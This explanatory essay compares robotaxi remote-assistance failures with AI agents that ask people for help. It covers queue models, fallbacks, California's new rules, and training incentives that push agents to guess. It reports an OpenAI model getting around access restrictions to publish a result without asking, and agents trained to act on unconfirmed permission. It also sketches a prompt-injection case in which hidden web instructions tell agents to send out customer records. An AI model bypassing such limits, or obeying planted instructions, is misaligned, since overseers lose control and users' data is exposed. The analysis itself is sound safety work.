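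Taking cars off the road is quicker. In the same model, halving the fleet to 415 cars cuts the wait from 205 seconds to 28, and below 350 cars there is no lasting queue. This supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended service sooner, if the cars can find somewhere to park.

### One answer for the whole fleet

Waymo's remedies are mostly meant to keep its cars from needing to ask. The company can now mark whole regions as without power, and its filing described an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In its blog post, Waymo also promised fleet-wide updates that let the cars cross dark signals "more decisively".

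The alert is useful, but it fires only after a surge has begun. If every car in the model met the blackout at the same moment, about 350 would be stopped within two minutes. On 20 December the build-up was slower, and an alert at 5 PM might have saved much of the 55 minutes before the suspension. But Waymo had been detecting dark signals since noon. A trigger based on the number of dark signals that cars cross, whether or not they ask for help, could have given hours of warning.

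Marking the region addresses the cause more directly, because it makes the cars less likely to be wrong. Suppose that on an ordinary day 100 in every 100,000 signals are dark, and that a car mistakes a working signal for a dark one once in 10,000 times. The car then sees 100 signals that are dark and about 10 that only look dark, so a signal that looks dark is working about 9% of the time. In a blackout that has put out half the signals, the car sees 50,000 dark ones and about 5 that only look dark, so the chance that a dark-looking signal is working falls to about 0.01%. Under the cost rule, with a threshold of 3%, the car should ask on the ordinary day and drive on in the blackout.

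"More decisively" could mean only that the cars have better information, or it could mean that Waymo has also raised the threshold for asking, so that they proceed with less certainty. There is a case for raising the threshold, since cars wait longer for an answer when the queue is long. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check. But a mistake also does more harm in a blackout, when pedestrians are crossing dark streets and fire engines are out. Giving the cars better information is safer than raising the threshold, and Waymo hasn't published results that would show how much of each it has done.

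The confirmation checks were sensible when Waymo adopted them. The company wrote that they date from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. In the model, a fleet of 83 cars, each asking for help every two minutes, would keep only 17 responders busy. A fleet ten times as large, with each car asking at the same rate, would overwhelm 70 responders.

Answering once for everyone is also risky, because one mistake reaches every car. Suppose that 800 cars each ask a question with the same answer, and that responders are wrong 1% of the time. If the cars ask separately, about eight get a wrong answer. If one person answers for the whole fleet, there is a 1% chance that all 800 do. The average number of errors is the same, but 800 cars making the same mistake at once is far worse than eight scattered errors.

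A shared answer therefore deserves much more checking. Answering 800 questions separately takes nearly seven hours of staff time. If three people each spent ten minutes on a single shared answer, the company would still save more than six hours. It also helps if each car can check the answer locally. Marking a region as dark by mistake does little harm if the cars there can detect that its signals are lit.

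Two later events in San Francisco tested Waymo's preparation for crowds and storms, but not its new handling of dark signals. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic near the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of battery, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. More responders could not have recharged them. On 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet before a forecast storm and paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Two cars still got into trouble on flooded streets, but the queue model supports cutting the fleet in advance.

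### When the connection fails

In December 2025, the cars could reach Waymo but had to wait for a person. In an earlier jam, on 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood, while others stalled near a music festival in Golden Gate Park. Cruise told reporters that the festival crowd had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its connection to the cars.

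The evidence for this is fair but not independent. The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach* reports that a Cruise manager told a city supervisor the festival had affected mobile coverage and remote advisers' ability to route cars. Police confirmed the explanation, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023), but they may have been repeating what Cruise told them. North Beach is also about four miles from the festival, so an overloaded network there is less obvious.

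SFist (2023) reprinted a social media post claiming that, according to talk on a radio scanner, all of Cruise's agents were busy at the time. Nobody has confirmed that claim. Both explanations could be true, since a slow connection makes each answer take longer and so keeps agents busy. In the queue formula, doubling s, the time per answer, has the same effect as halving the number of agents.

A larger stoppage occurred in Wuhan, China, at about 9 PM on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu halted, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" in a preliminary finding, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger was told on screen to expect staff within five minutes. Nobody came, and when the passenger pressed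 the emergency button, the reply was that staff were on their way.

The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cited local reports that some passengers were in their cars for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), later said the cars stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform. It also mentioned several rear-end collisions. Its explanation is not an official finding, but it would account for so many cars stopping at the same time.

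If that account is right, more remote responders could not have prevented the stoppage, because the cars had lost contact with them. There were too few people on the ground who could reach the cars. China then suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months, and *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported their return in July.

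A company therefore needs to plan both for too many requests and for failures in which a hundred cars at once cannot ask for help.

### Agents that share a model

AI agents have even more in common than the taxis in a fleet. Thousands of them may run on the same model and depend on the same few websites and online services. When a popular service goes down, a site changes its layout, or an attacker plants a new kind of trap, many agents in different companies and countries can run into the problem within minutes.

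*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured part of this tendency by comparing the mistakes of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

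*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found a stronger pattern on questions about Colombian law. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because nobody would know in advance which model would be best. But 15 models with independent errors should have gained far more from voting.

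These studies measured wrong answers, not help requests. It is reasonable to expect models that make the same mistakes to become unsure in the same places, but neither study tested this. Anthropic's usage figures can't settle it either, because they are averages over sessions, which would not show a thousand agents stopping in the same minute.

The effect of a surge would depend on who answers. If a changed website stops 1,000 agents that belong to 1,000 different users, each user gets one question and there is no queue. Long waits can occur when many agents share a few reviewers. Suppose a company has four reviewers for 100 agents, and each agent needs a two-minute answer after every hour of work. The reviewers are busy about 80% of the time, and an agent waits a minute or two. If a supplier then redesigns its website and every agent needs help after every ten minutes of work instead of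 every hour, the average wait would rise to 38 minutes, and each agent would work for only ten minutes out of every fifty.

The company could avoid most of that wait by grouping requests with the same cause, as Waymo does when it marks a region. If all 100 agents need to know where the supplier has moved its order form, one reviewer can find it and tell all of them. During an outage, one message that the service will be back at 4 PM can stop every agent from asking. But some questions that look the same need different answers. If the supplier asks each buyer to accept new delivery terms on its new site, the right reply depends on whose order it is, and a blanket yes would commit buyers who can't accept a late delivery to terms that allow one.

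Attacks need more caution. An attacker might hide an instruction on a web page that many agents read, such as one to send customer records to an outside address. If the agents ask for approval, reviewers suddenly receive many nearly identical requests, which is when they are most tempted to approve them all at once. Refusing them all is much safer, since a mistaken refusal only delays some work. One reviewer should be able to stop all the agents, but approving the action for all of them should require at least two people who have looked at the original page.

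An attacker could also cause a surge on purpose. Anyone who learns what makes an agent ask for help can trigger thousands of harmless requests to tire the reviewers, then slip in a harmful one. Robotaxi companies face a smaller version of this risk, because a prankster with traffic cones can trigger requests only from the cars on one street.

Shared errors can also do harm without causing a surge in requests. Suppose the supplier's new site lists the price of a box of four chairs where it used to list the price of one chair. Agents that share a model may all misread it in the same way and order four times as many chairs as they need. Because they are confident, none of them asks for help, and the reviewers get no requests about the error.

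A second model that checks the agents' work may not catch this. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The effect was larger when the two models came from the same company. A company that wants an independent check is therefore better off using a monitor from a different developer than the agent's, though this only reduces the problem.

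Disagreement between models may be more useful than their majority vote. In the Colombian test, the majority vote of 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but at least one model was right on 98.4%, including about nine tenths of those the vote got wrong. A system that asked a human whenever the models disagreed would have caught nearly all of the vote's mistakes. It would also have sent many needless questions, because 15 models of mixed quality disagree often. A confusing change to a popular website would make them disagree everywhere at once.

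## What the system does when nobody answers

Any help request can go unanswered because the responder is busy, the connection has failed or the user is asleep. What happens next depends on the system's fallback. The last resort for all driverless vehicles is to reach a minimal risk condition without help.

### Stopping without help

Under Aurora's safety requirements, Interiano wrote, a truck should stay safe if a specialist does not respond "for whatever reason". Zoox's robotaxis can pull over without a connection. Motional's vehicles usually stop before requesting help, so an unanswered request leaves them stopped, and the company may send field staff if nobody can solve the problem remotely. Nuro's vehicles come to a "safe state" after a total loss of connection. Tesla's letter explains how operators can move a stuck car, but not what the car does when no operator replies.

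To stop in a good place, the ADS has to find a space, perhaps change lanes, and park. If the ADS has failed, the car may only be able to brake to a controlled stop wherever it is. Under rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, manufacturers must describe both how the ADS reaches a minimal risk condition and how a driverless vehicle stops if the ADS can't do so, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

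An unanswered question should be easier to handle than a hardware failure, because the sensors, computers and brakes all still work. A car waiting for advice can usually still drive to the kerb. But during the San Francisco blackout, many Waymo cars stayed in the road.

### Waymo's two statements

On 30 January 2026, Waymo told California's utilities regulator that cars that ask for confirmation at a dark traffic signal "wait until their requests are addressed". Eighteen days later, McNamara wrote to Senator Markey that the automated driving system "continues to make decisions independently" while a request is open, and that it answers most of its own questions.

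Both statements can be true, because standing still is also a driving decision. A car that has asked about cones can slow down, watch the traffic and change lanes if a gap opens. For a car that has asked whether it may enter a junction with a dark signal, the cautious choice is to wait behind the line. The ADS is still driving, because it holds the brakes and watches for hazards, but the car doesn't go until somebody replies.

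The letter is still misleading about this type of request. McNamara called the responder's reply advice that the ADS may use or reject. At a dark signal, the reply worked more like permission, since a car that had asked would not cross without it. He also said that cars ask even when they could confidently proceed, so some of the waiting cars may not have needed an answer. Waymo had updated its handling of dark signals by early March, so the letter may describe the newer behaviour better than the behaviour in December.

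The two statements also leave open what a car does when it is still connected but the answer is late. McNamara wrote that a car that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. In the blackout, the cars were probably still connected and waiting their turn, so a fallback triggered by a lost connection would not have started. Each car could expect an answer at any moment.

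A time limit on waiting for an answer would close the gap. After a minute, for example, a car could turn off the road and park, or treat the intersection as a four-way stop, as Waymo says its cars already do at dark signals. Parking is safer if the car is unsure whether the signal is dark. If it is sure and asked only for confirmation, crossing with care does less harm than blocking the intersection. Waymo has not said whether its cars now have such a limit.

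### Safe for whom?

Stopping is the standard fallback because a stopped car is unlikely to hit anyone. But a car stopped in a traffic lane shifts some of the danger to other people. Drivers behind it may brake late or swerve, and it may block an ambulance.

The harm also grows with time. Suppose a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour and a stopped car blocks it completely. After 30 seconds, five vehicles are waiting. After five minutes there are 50, in a queue 375 metres long at 7.5 metres each, which could block several junctions behind it. So a stop that is harmless for a few seconds becomes a hazard if the answer takes minutes. Under the cost rule, the cost of asking includes the delay to everyone stuck behind the car, although the company doesn't bear it.

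Official definitions differ on when a stop counts as a problem. California's utilities regulator defines a stoppage event as a stop that lasts at least 120 seconds and ends only with outside help, which can be remote. The DMV's new reports cover "vehicle immobilization", which means a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone must retrieve the car or drive it. More than 96% of the stops that Waymo logged in the blackout ended with the car driving on by itself, so they would not count as immobilizations, however long they lasted. The cars that staff collected from parking spaces would not count either, because they were not in a traffic lane.

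The DMV reports will still be useful for the worst cases. Companies must report how long each immobilization lasted, the speed limit of the road, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks or was one of several stuck at once. Before these rules, the DMV learned of such incidents from social media and the news. But a city will also need the utilities regulator's count to know how often late answers hold up its traffic.

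### Police and firefighters as the fallback

When a company does not answer, whoever needs the road usually has to deal with the car. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, told city supervisors that crews who phone Waymo about a stalled car sometimes can't get through, and that sometimes the remote staff can't move the car, so the crew has to. City leaders complained that this turned first responders into "default roadside assistance", KQED reported.

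During the blackout, Waymo's own staff and tow trucks made nearly all the retrievals, and the company knew of only two cars that first responders had moved. That count leaves out most of the work the cars created for emergency services. A dispatcher who spends 53 minutes on hold can't answer other calls, and the crew waits beside the car in the meantime.

The law had allowed this. Writing for the association that represents California's cities, Conklin noted in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) that companies had no duty to send anyone when their cars crashed or blocked a road. The problem also extended beyond one night and one city. In July 2026, the federal road safety regulator wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements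 For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

### What California now requires

California has responded with two laws. The legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024 after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, and its emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of it applies from July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reprints the text of both.

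| Duty of the company | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first responders who call by phone or through the car's voice link | 30 seconds | July 2026 |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area that an official has identified | 2 minutes | July 2026 |
| Acknowledge the official's message | 2 minutes | July 2028 |
| Send a technician to a stuck car | Dispatch immediately, with arrival times in DMV guidelines | July 2028 |
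| Tell local authorities where the affected cars are in a fleetwide failure | Immediately | July 2028 |

The 30-second rule covers calls from people but not requests from cars, so a car at a dark signal could wait ten minutes for a reply without the company breaking the rule. The person who answers a call must know the situation of the company's vehicles and be able to do at least one of three things: immobilize the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A company without remote driving can therefore comply by letting a police officer drive the car away, as happened in Austin.

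Meeting the limit should not be expensive. San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times during the blackout. If those calls came over five hours and each took ten minutes, they would have kept about one person busy. By Erlang's formula, with four people doing nothing else, only 2% of callers would have had to wait. Police and firefighters in the street may have made many more calls, but a small team could handle even several times as many. That team should be separate from the one answering the cars, because both queues grow at the same time.

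The two-minute rule sets a deadline for the company to send the instruction, but not for the cars to leave. Transport Topics reports that the DMV's rules also require cars already inside the area to leave, which a car stuck in traffic can't do. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that an earlier draft went further than the statute on these messages, and that the DMV amended it after companies and others objected.

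The DMV enforces AB 1777 through permits. It cannot renew a company's permit or let the company expand unless the company certifies that it fully complies with the law. Because companies certify their own compliance, a slow hotline might come to light only when a dispatcher complains.

SB 1246 comes closer to addressing the problem of cars that wait. It requires a company to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in its own planning, and enough staff to respond immediately to every call or incident in which someone requests support. The only exception is for mobile network failures outside the company's direct control. The overloaded network that Cruise blamed for the North Beach jam might have qualified, but a long queue at the company's own centre would not. However, a company that expects small surges can plan for few sessions.

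The new local incident technicians go to the car in person and must have the authority and the means to drive or tow it away. They may work for the company or a contractor. The company must send one as soon as it learns that a car is stuck and blocking traffic, or when an official asks. Cities can sue for up to $5,000 each time the company fails to do so. They can also seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

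The 30 minutes start when the crew asks for a technician, which short accounts of the law, such as Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026), leave out. For the ambulance that a Waymo car delayed by 40 minutes in the blackout, the larger penalty would have been possible only if the crew had asked within the first ten minutes. If a crew moves the car itself without asking for a technician, the 30 minutes never start.

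Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. One required a technician on the scene within ten minutes, and a later one within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*. The final law leaves arrival times to DMV guidelines due by July 2028. A draft analysed by the California Assembly also required at least one remote assistant or driver for every five passenger vehicles. Waymo would have needed 600 people on duty for its 3,000 cars, instead of 70. The ratio would have required the same number of staff however rarely the cars needed help, so dropping it was reasonable, but the remaining capacity rule is much harder for an outsider to check.

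The rule on location also became narrower. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The law defines remote assistants separately and does not apply this rule to them, although the legislature wrote in its findings that anyone giving remote input should be in the country. Waymo can therefore keep its staff in the Philippines. Tesla's operators, who can drive the cars, already work in the United States.

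From July 2028, companies must also give the DMV quarterly records of technicians' response times and of how they handled fleetwide failures. The DMV will publish summaries for each company. These will be the first regular public figures on how long people wait for a robotaxi company to deal with a stuck car.

### What an agent can do instead

Stopping is often a good fallback for an AI agent too, since a stopped agent, unlike a stopped car, rarely blocks a road. But an agent usually has more choices than a car, and the best one depends on what it asked and the state in which it has left its work.

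| Option | Main cost | When it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The task stands still until someone returns | The current state is stable |
| Continue with reversible steps | Undoing them if the answer goes the other way | The agent can fully undo them, and nobody relies on the result yet |
| Switch to other work | Several questions may be waiting when the user returns | The other work does not depend on the answer |
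| Take a stated default | A user who missed the message loses the choice | The agent already has the authority, and the user had a fair chance to object |
| Hand over to another person | That person has to read the history | They know enough and have the right to decide |
| Proceed on a best guess | A wrong guess may go unnoticed | Only a fact is missing, and a mistake is cheap to correct |

Halting suits an agent that is about to pay an invoice into an account it has never used before, because the payment can wait until morning and money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. Halting alone would be a poor choice for an agent that has rented 20 cloud computers for a test and stops to ask which test to run next. At $3 an hour each, nine idle hours would cost $540. The agent should save the results and switch the machines off before it waits.

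The agent with 400 duplicate files could move them to a holding folder and leave the deletion until the user replies. The move is reversible only if nothing else needs the files in the meantime. If a payroll program reads one of them at midnight, moving it does damage, even though the agent can easily put it back. Sending an email or publishing a document is never reversible, because the agent can't make people forget what they have read.

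Switching to other work works best when the question affects only a small part of the task. The coding agent that needs a time zone for its daily sales report can design the layout and write the rest of the code, leaving the time zone as a setting to fill in later. The agent choosing between suppliers B and C has less to do while it waits, because almost everything that follows depends on which one delivers the chairs.

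An agent can state a default, which is what it will do if nobody answers. When a Waymo car asks a responder to confirm a collision, for example, it pulls over whether or not it gets the confirmation. The purchasing agent might write, "Supplier B will hold its price until Thursday at 5 PM. I will order from B at 4 PM unless you object." This is within its authority if the manager told it to choose a supplier and buy. The agent must send the message early enough to give the manager a realistic chance to reply, so 3:55 PM would be too late. The default should also be the easiest option to reverse, which might be paying B a refundable deposit.

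When a responder is missing, robotaxi companies hand the work to another. If one of Waymo's centres fails, its software passes the work to another centre, and Zoox can transfer sessions in the same way. If the engineer doesn't answer, the request to delete old login sessions could go to a colleague on call, who can judge it from the facts it contains. The chair order needs someone who knows the moving plans, so the manager could name a deputy before leaving for the day.

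An agent can reasonably guess the greeting in a draft letter, and often the time zone. Suppose it has a 70% chance of guessing the time zone correctly and needs 20 minutes to redo the report if it is wrong. Guessing then loses six minutes on average, while waiting could take the whole night. The agent must still put its guess where the user will see it, such as in the first line of the report. A goal is much harder to guess than a setting, and Huang and colleagues' agents finished few of the tasks in which the goal was missing.

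How an agent should handle silence depends on whether it asked a clarifying question or requested approval. If a clarifying question goes unanswered, the agent still has permission to do the task, so it can look for the missing fact or make a cautious assumption. An unanswered approval request leaves the agent without permission, so it must treat a timeout as a refusal for now, however confident it is, unless the user agreed in advance what silence would mean.

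### What current products do

Products handle unanswered approval requests differently. By default, Claude Code can read files without asking but needs permission for actions such as editing them, so an unanswered request holds up the work until the user comes back. This is safe in most cases, but a user who returns after lunch may find that the agent stopped two minutes after they left. Avoiding such waits is one reason to switch on automatic approval, which lets the agent continue without asking.

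When Cursor's classifier mode blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to do it. This keeps the work going, and it's a good solution when the agent chose a needlessly risky method. It works less well when the goal of the action is the problem, because a second method may do the same harm.

An internal OpenAI model got around restrictions on outside access to publish its contest result when it should have asked first. This was not a timeout, because the model had not sent a request. OpenAI then added a monitor that stops the session and alerts the user, which restores the wait for an answer.

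An agent should be able to tell a block it may work around from a decision that belongs to a person. The software around the model can help by giving it different messages for "this command is unsafe", "the user refused" and "the user has not replied". If the command is unsafe, the agent may try another method. If the user refused, it should drop the action. If the user has not replied, it can do other work but must not reach the same result by another route.

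### When stopping is the worst choice

Some tasks pass through states that are worse than either the beginning or the end. Suppose an agent is moving two million order records for the online shop from an old database table to a new one, a migration that an engineer has approved. The agent moves the records in batches over six hours, deleting each batch from the old table as it goes. The shop's website now reads only the new table, so customers can't see orders that haven't moved yet.

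At 11 PM, halfway through moving orders to a new table, the agent finds 212 orders with no delivery address, which the new table does not allow. It asks the engineer whether to delete them, but the engineer is asleep until 8 AM. If the agent stops and waits, about a million orders stay invisible for nine hours, and for up to three more while it finishes. If it skips the 212 and continues, all the others are visible by 2 AM.

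The engineer has not approved deleting the 212 orders, but the agent can carry on by copying them to a separate table, finishing the rest, and leaving a note for the morning. The original approval covers finishing the migration, and setting the odd records aside loses no data. Similarly, a car that is already in the middle of a junction when a doubt arises should clear the junction first and wait on the other side.

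If the agent instead found that the new table was rounding every price to a whole dollar, finishing the move would corrupt the remaining records too. The agent should then move the orders back. That might also take three hours, but it would restore the correct prices from the shop's backup and leave the website working as before. Stopping partway is the worst choice in both cases.

### Arranging a task so that every pause is stable

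The agent could have avoided the problem with a better plan. Engineers often split a migration into steps that each leave the shop working, and this one could be split as follows.

| Step | State if the agent stops afterwards |
|---|---|
| Create the new table beside the old one | The website uses the old table as before |
| Save every new order in both tables, and copy the existing orders across | The website still uses the old table, and the copy may be incomplete |
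| Compare the two tables | The agent has a list of differences, including the 212 orders |
| Switch the website to the new table | The website uses the new table, and the engineer can switch back |
| Delete the old table a week later | Nobody can switch back |

The agent would still find the 212 orders at 11 PM, but it could wait until morning without any customer noticing. It should ask about them before the fourth step and ask for permission again before the fifth, the only one that can't be undone. This requires keeping a second copy of two million records for a week and adding some code that saves new orders twice, which is a small burden for a shop that takes orders all night.

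The same approach works outside databases. A coding agent can work on a separate copy of the program, so that an abandoned change never reaches users. An agent that writes to customers can draft all its emails and send them after a single approval. A purchasing agent can ask suppliers to hold a price before it asks the manager to choose. Each agent does as much as possible before the step that commits someone, and asks at the last point where waiting is harmless.

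The agent also needs a checkpoint at each of those points, a saved record from which work can restart. For the migration, the record would list the finished steps, the open question, any assumptions and how to undo the latest change. It helps when a reply is slow, but also if the engineer hands the job to a colleague or the agent loses track of its instructions over a long run, a problem OpenAI found in its own models.

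Some tasks have hardly any stable points where an agent can wait for an answer. An agent bidding in a live auction or negotiating by phone can't pause for even a minute. The user has to settle the likely questions beforehand, for example by setting a top price of $2,000 and telling the agent to drop out above it. If the user can't set those limits in advance, someone with the authority to answer needs to be available throughout, as a robotaxi company's staff are.

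## Why companies and training push systems to ask less

Keeping a person available to answer questions costs money, and users who delegate a task usually want to stop thinking about it. A company can reduce both problems by making its systems ask less often. This is an improvement if the system has learned to handle alone what it used to ask about, but it may only mean that the system takes more risks. Running costs, training methods and product design all push towards fewer questions in either case.

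### What each answer costs

Waymo needs about 300 employees to staff its 70 remote assistance posts around the clock. If each cost the company $50,000 a year (an invented figure), the total would be $15 million. Waymo was giving rides at a rate of 20.8 million a year in February 2026, so remote assistance would cost about 72 cents a ride, and halving the requests would save at most 36 cents. Kyle Vogt's view that Cruise had little to gain from reducing its requests much further therefore seems plausible for a company of Waymo's size.

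The pressure to ask less increases as a company grows. If Waymo gave ten times as many rides with the same ratio of staff to cars, it would have to recruit, train and recertify 3,000 people. McNamara told Senator Markey that staffing levels "will change accordingly" as the cars improve, so Waymo already expects the cars to ask for less help per mile.

An agent's requests for help take up its users' attention instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes Cursor's tests of the model before its release. GPT-5 sometimes stopped to ask for clarification or the next step, and Cursor found that this caused unnecessary friction in longer tasks. Cursor therefore rewrote its instructions so that the agent would interrupt less.

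Investors also have a reason to prefer a low help rate, because a company whose cars rarely need people can expand without hiring as quickly. The evidence that they act on this preference is indirect. When Cruise's help rate became public in 2023, much of the coverage treated it as a sign that the cars were not really autonomous. Any company that publishes a high rate risks the same reaction, even if its cars ask for help often because the company is cautious.

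### Learning or a lower standard

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo wrote that it was refining its confirmation checks at dark signals "to match our current scale". Adding cars to a fleet does not by itself make any of them better at crossing a dark junction, so whether the change is an improvement depends on how scale affects the terms in the rule that a system should ask when p > c/L + h.

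A large fleet gathers evidence about p, the car's chance of error, faster than a small one. Suppose responders had agreed with the car's own judgement in 3,000 dark-signal checks in a row. When there are no errors in n independent cases, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so here it would be below 0.1%. A small fleet might need years to collect 3,000 checks, but Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. If Waymo dropped a check because of a record like this, the decision would be based on evidence.

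Scale also raises c, the cost of asking, because a big fleet can overwhelm its responders. If Waymo raised the threshold for asking only for this reason, its cars would cross more junctions alone with no better judgement than before. A company also partly controls c through how many responders it employs and how many cars it keeps on the road. It could hire too few people, see that answers are slow, and conclude that its cars should ask less.

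Motional's falling share of questions about static obstacles is a clearer case of learning, because better lane changes make many of those questions unnecessary.

### How training rewards a lucky guess

Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Suppose an agent is asked to repair software, but the request leaves out a necessary detail. Automated tests score the repair, which earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the agent guesses the detail, the repair passes 40% of the time. If the agent asks for the detail, nobody in the training environment can answer, so the attempt ends and earns 0.

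An agent might start by asking in 20 of 100 attempts and guessing in the other 80. About 32 guesses succeed, so the average score is 0.32. A typical training method makes an action more likely if it scored above the average and less likely if it scored below. Guesses averaged 0.40 and questions 0, so the agent asks less in the next round. Once it asks in only 10 of 100 attempts, the average rises to 0.36, and questions fall further below it. Training continues this way until the agent hardly ever asks.

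The tests give a sensible question the same score as a failed repair, 0, and don't count the damage a wrong guess could do outside training. Guessing would therefore score higher on average than asking even if guesses succeeded only 1% of the time.

A developer can change the result by changing the rewards. The table gives the average score for guessing in a hard case, with a 40% chance of success, and in an easy case, with an 85% chance.

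| Reward rule | Guess, hard case | Guess, easy case | Ask | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success earns 1 and nobody answers | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0 | Never to ask |
| As above, but a wrong guess loses 1 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | To stop and ask in the hard case |
| A simulated user answers, and 90% of attempts then succeed | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Always to ask |
| As above, but each question costs 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.80 | To ask in the hard case |

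Penalising wrong guesses stops the agent from guessing in the hard case, but the task remains unfinished because nobody answers its questions. Adding a simulated user makes questions useful, and a small penalty for each one prevents needless questions. The last row applies the cost rule with L = 1, c = 0.1 and h = 0.1, so the agent should ask when its chance of error is above 20%.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found the same effect in experiments on real models. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, they tested models on math problems with missing or ambiguous information, which the models should have declined to answer. Standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which the models declined by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the models' tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

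Training can also teach an agent to act without permission. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small customer-service agents for an online shop, with a language model playing the customer. The reward depended only on whether the shop's database ended up in the right state. In tests, they replaced some of the customer's sentences with a marker meaning "inaudible". When the missing sentence was the customer's "yes" to a proposed action, the agent before training asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training on conversations with no missing sentences, it went ahead 78% of the time.

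The customer had said "yes" in these cases, so the action was correct and the reward gave the agent no reason to check. But the agent had not received that permission, and in a real shop the missing answer could have been "no".

### Scoring that punishes "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, find the same incentive in the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for clarification. So a model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits when it does not know. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, compare this to students guessing in an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers.

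"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which scores an agent's software repair by whether it passes a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but its scoring guide might still rank that response below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

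Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that a model gains by answering only if its confidence is above t. At a target of 75%, the penalty would be 3 points (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula). A model that is 80% sure would then gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure would lose 0.2. The threshold is the same as Chow's from 1970, but the instructions state it in advance, so developers can check whether the model's behavior changes with the target.

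This reform would remove a penalty on asking but not teach models what to ask. The researchers' definition of an error leaves out mistakes that depend on something the user has not mentioned. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. Clarifying questions are meant to fill this kind of gap. The link from tests to training is partly an inference, because a test affects a model only if developers train or select models to do well on it. Developers have strong commercial reasons to do this, because customers compare models by their scores.

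### Training that teaches agents to ask

Penalties for wrong answers can make a model decline too often. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies training in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses a fixed penalty and declining to answer earns 0. The trained model drifted towards answering nothing, although a perfectly rational model would answer whenever it was confident enough for its expected reward to be above 0.

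This can happen because the model learns only from the answers it gives. If it answers with probability q, training changes its willingness to answer at a speed proportional to q(1 − q). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so its willingness changes about 25 times more slowly. If most of its early answers are wrong, the model almost stops answering, and by the time its knowledge has improved, it answers too rarely for training to reward the improvement. An agent that learns to ask about everything could get stuck in the same way.

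Training with simulated users can also teach an agent to ask vague questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for the information it drew out of a simulated user. The user was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of its request even when the agent only asked whether there was anything to add. The agent soon asked little else. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulated user, so that it would have to ask for specific facts.

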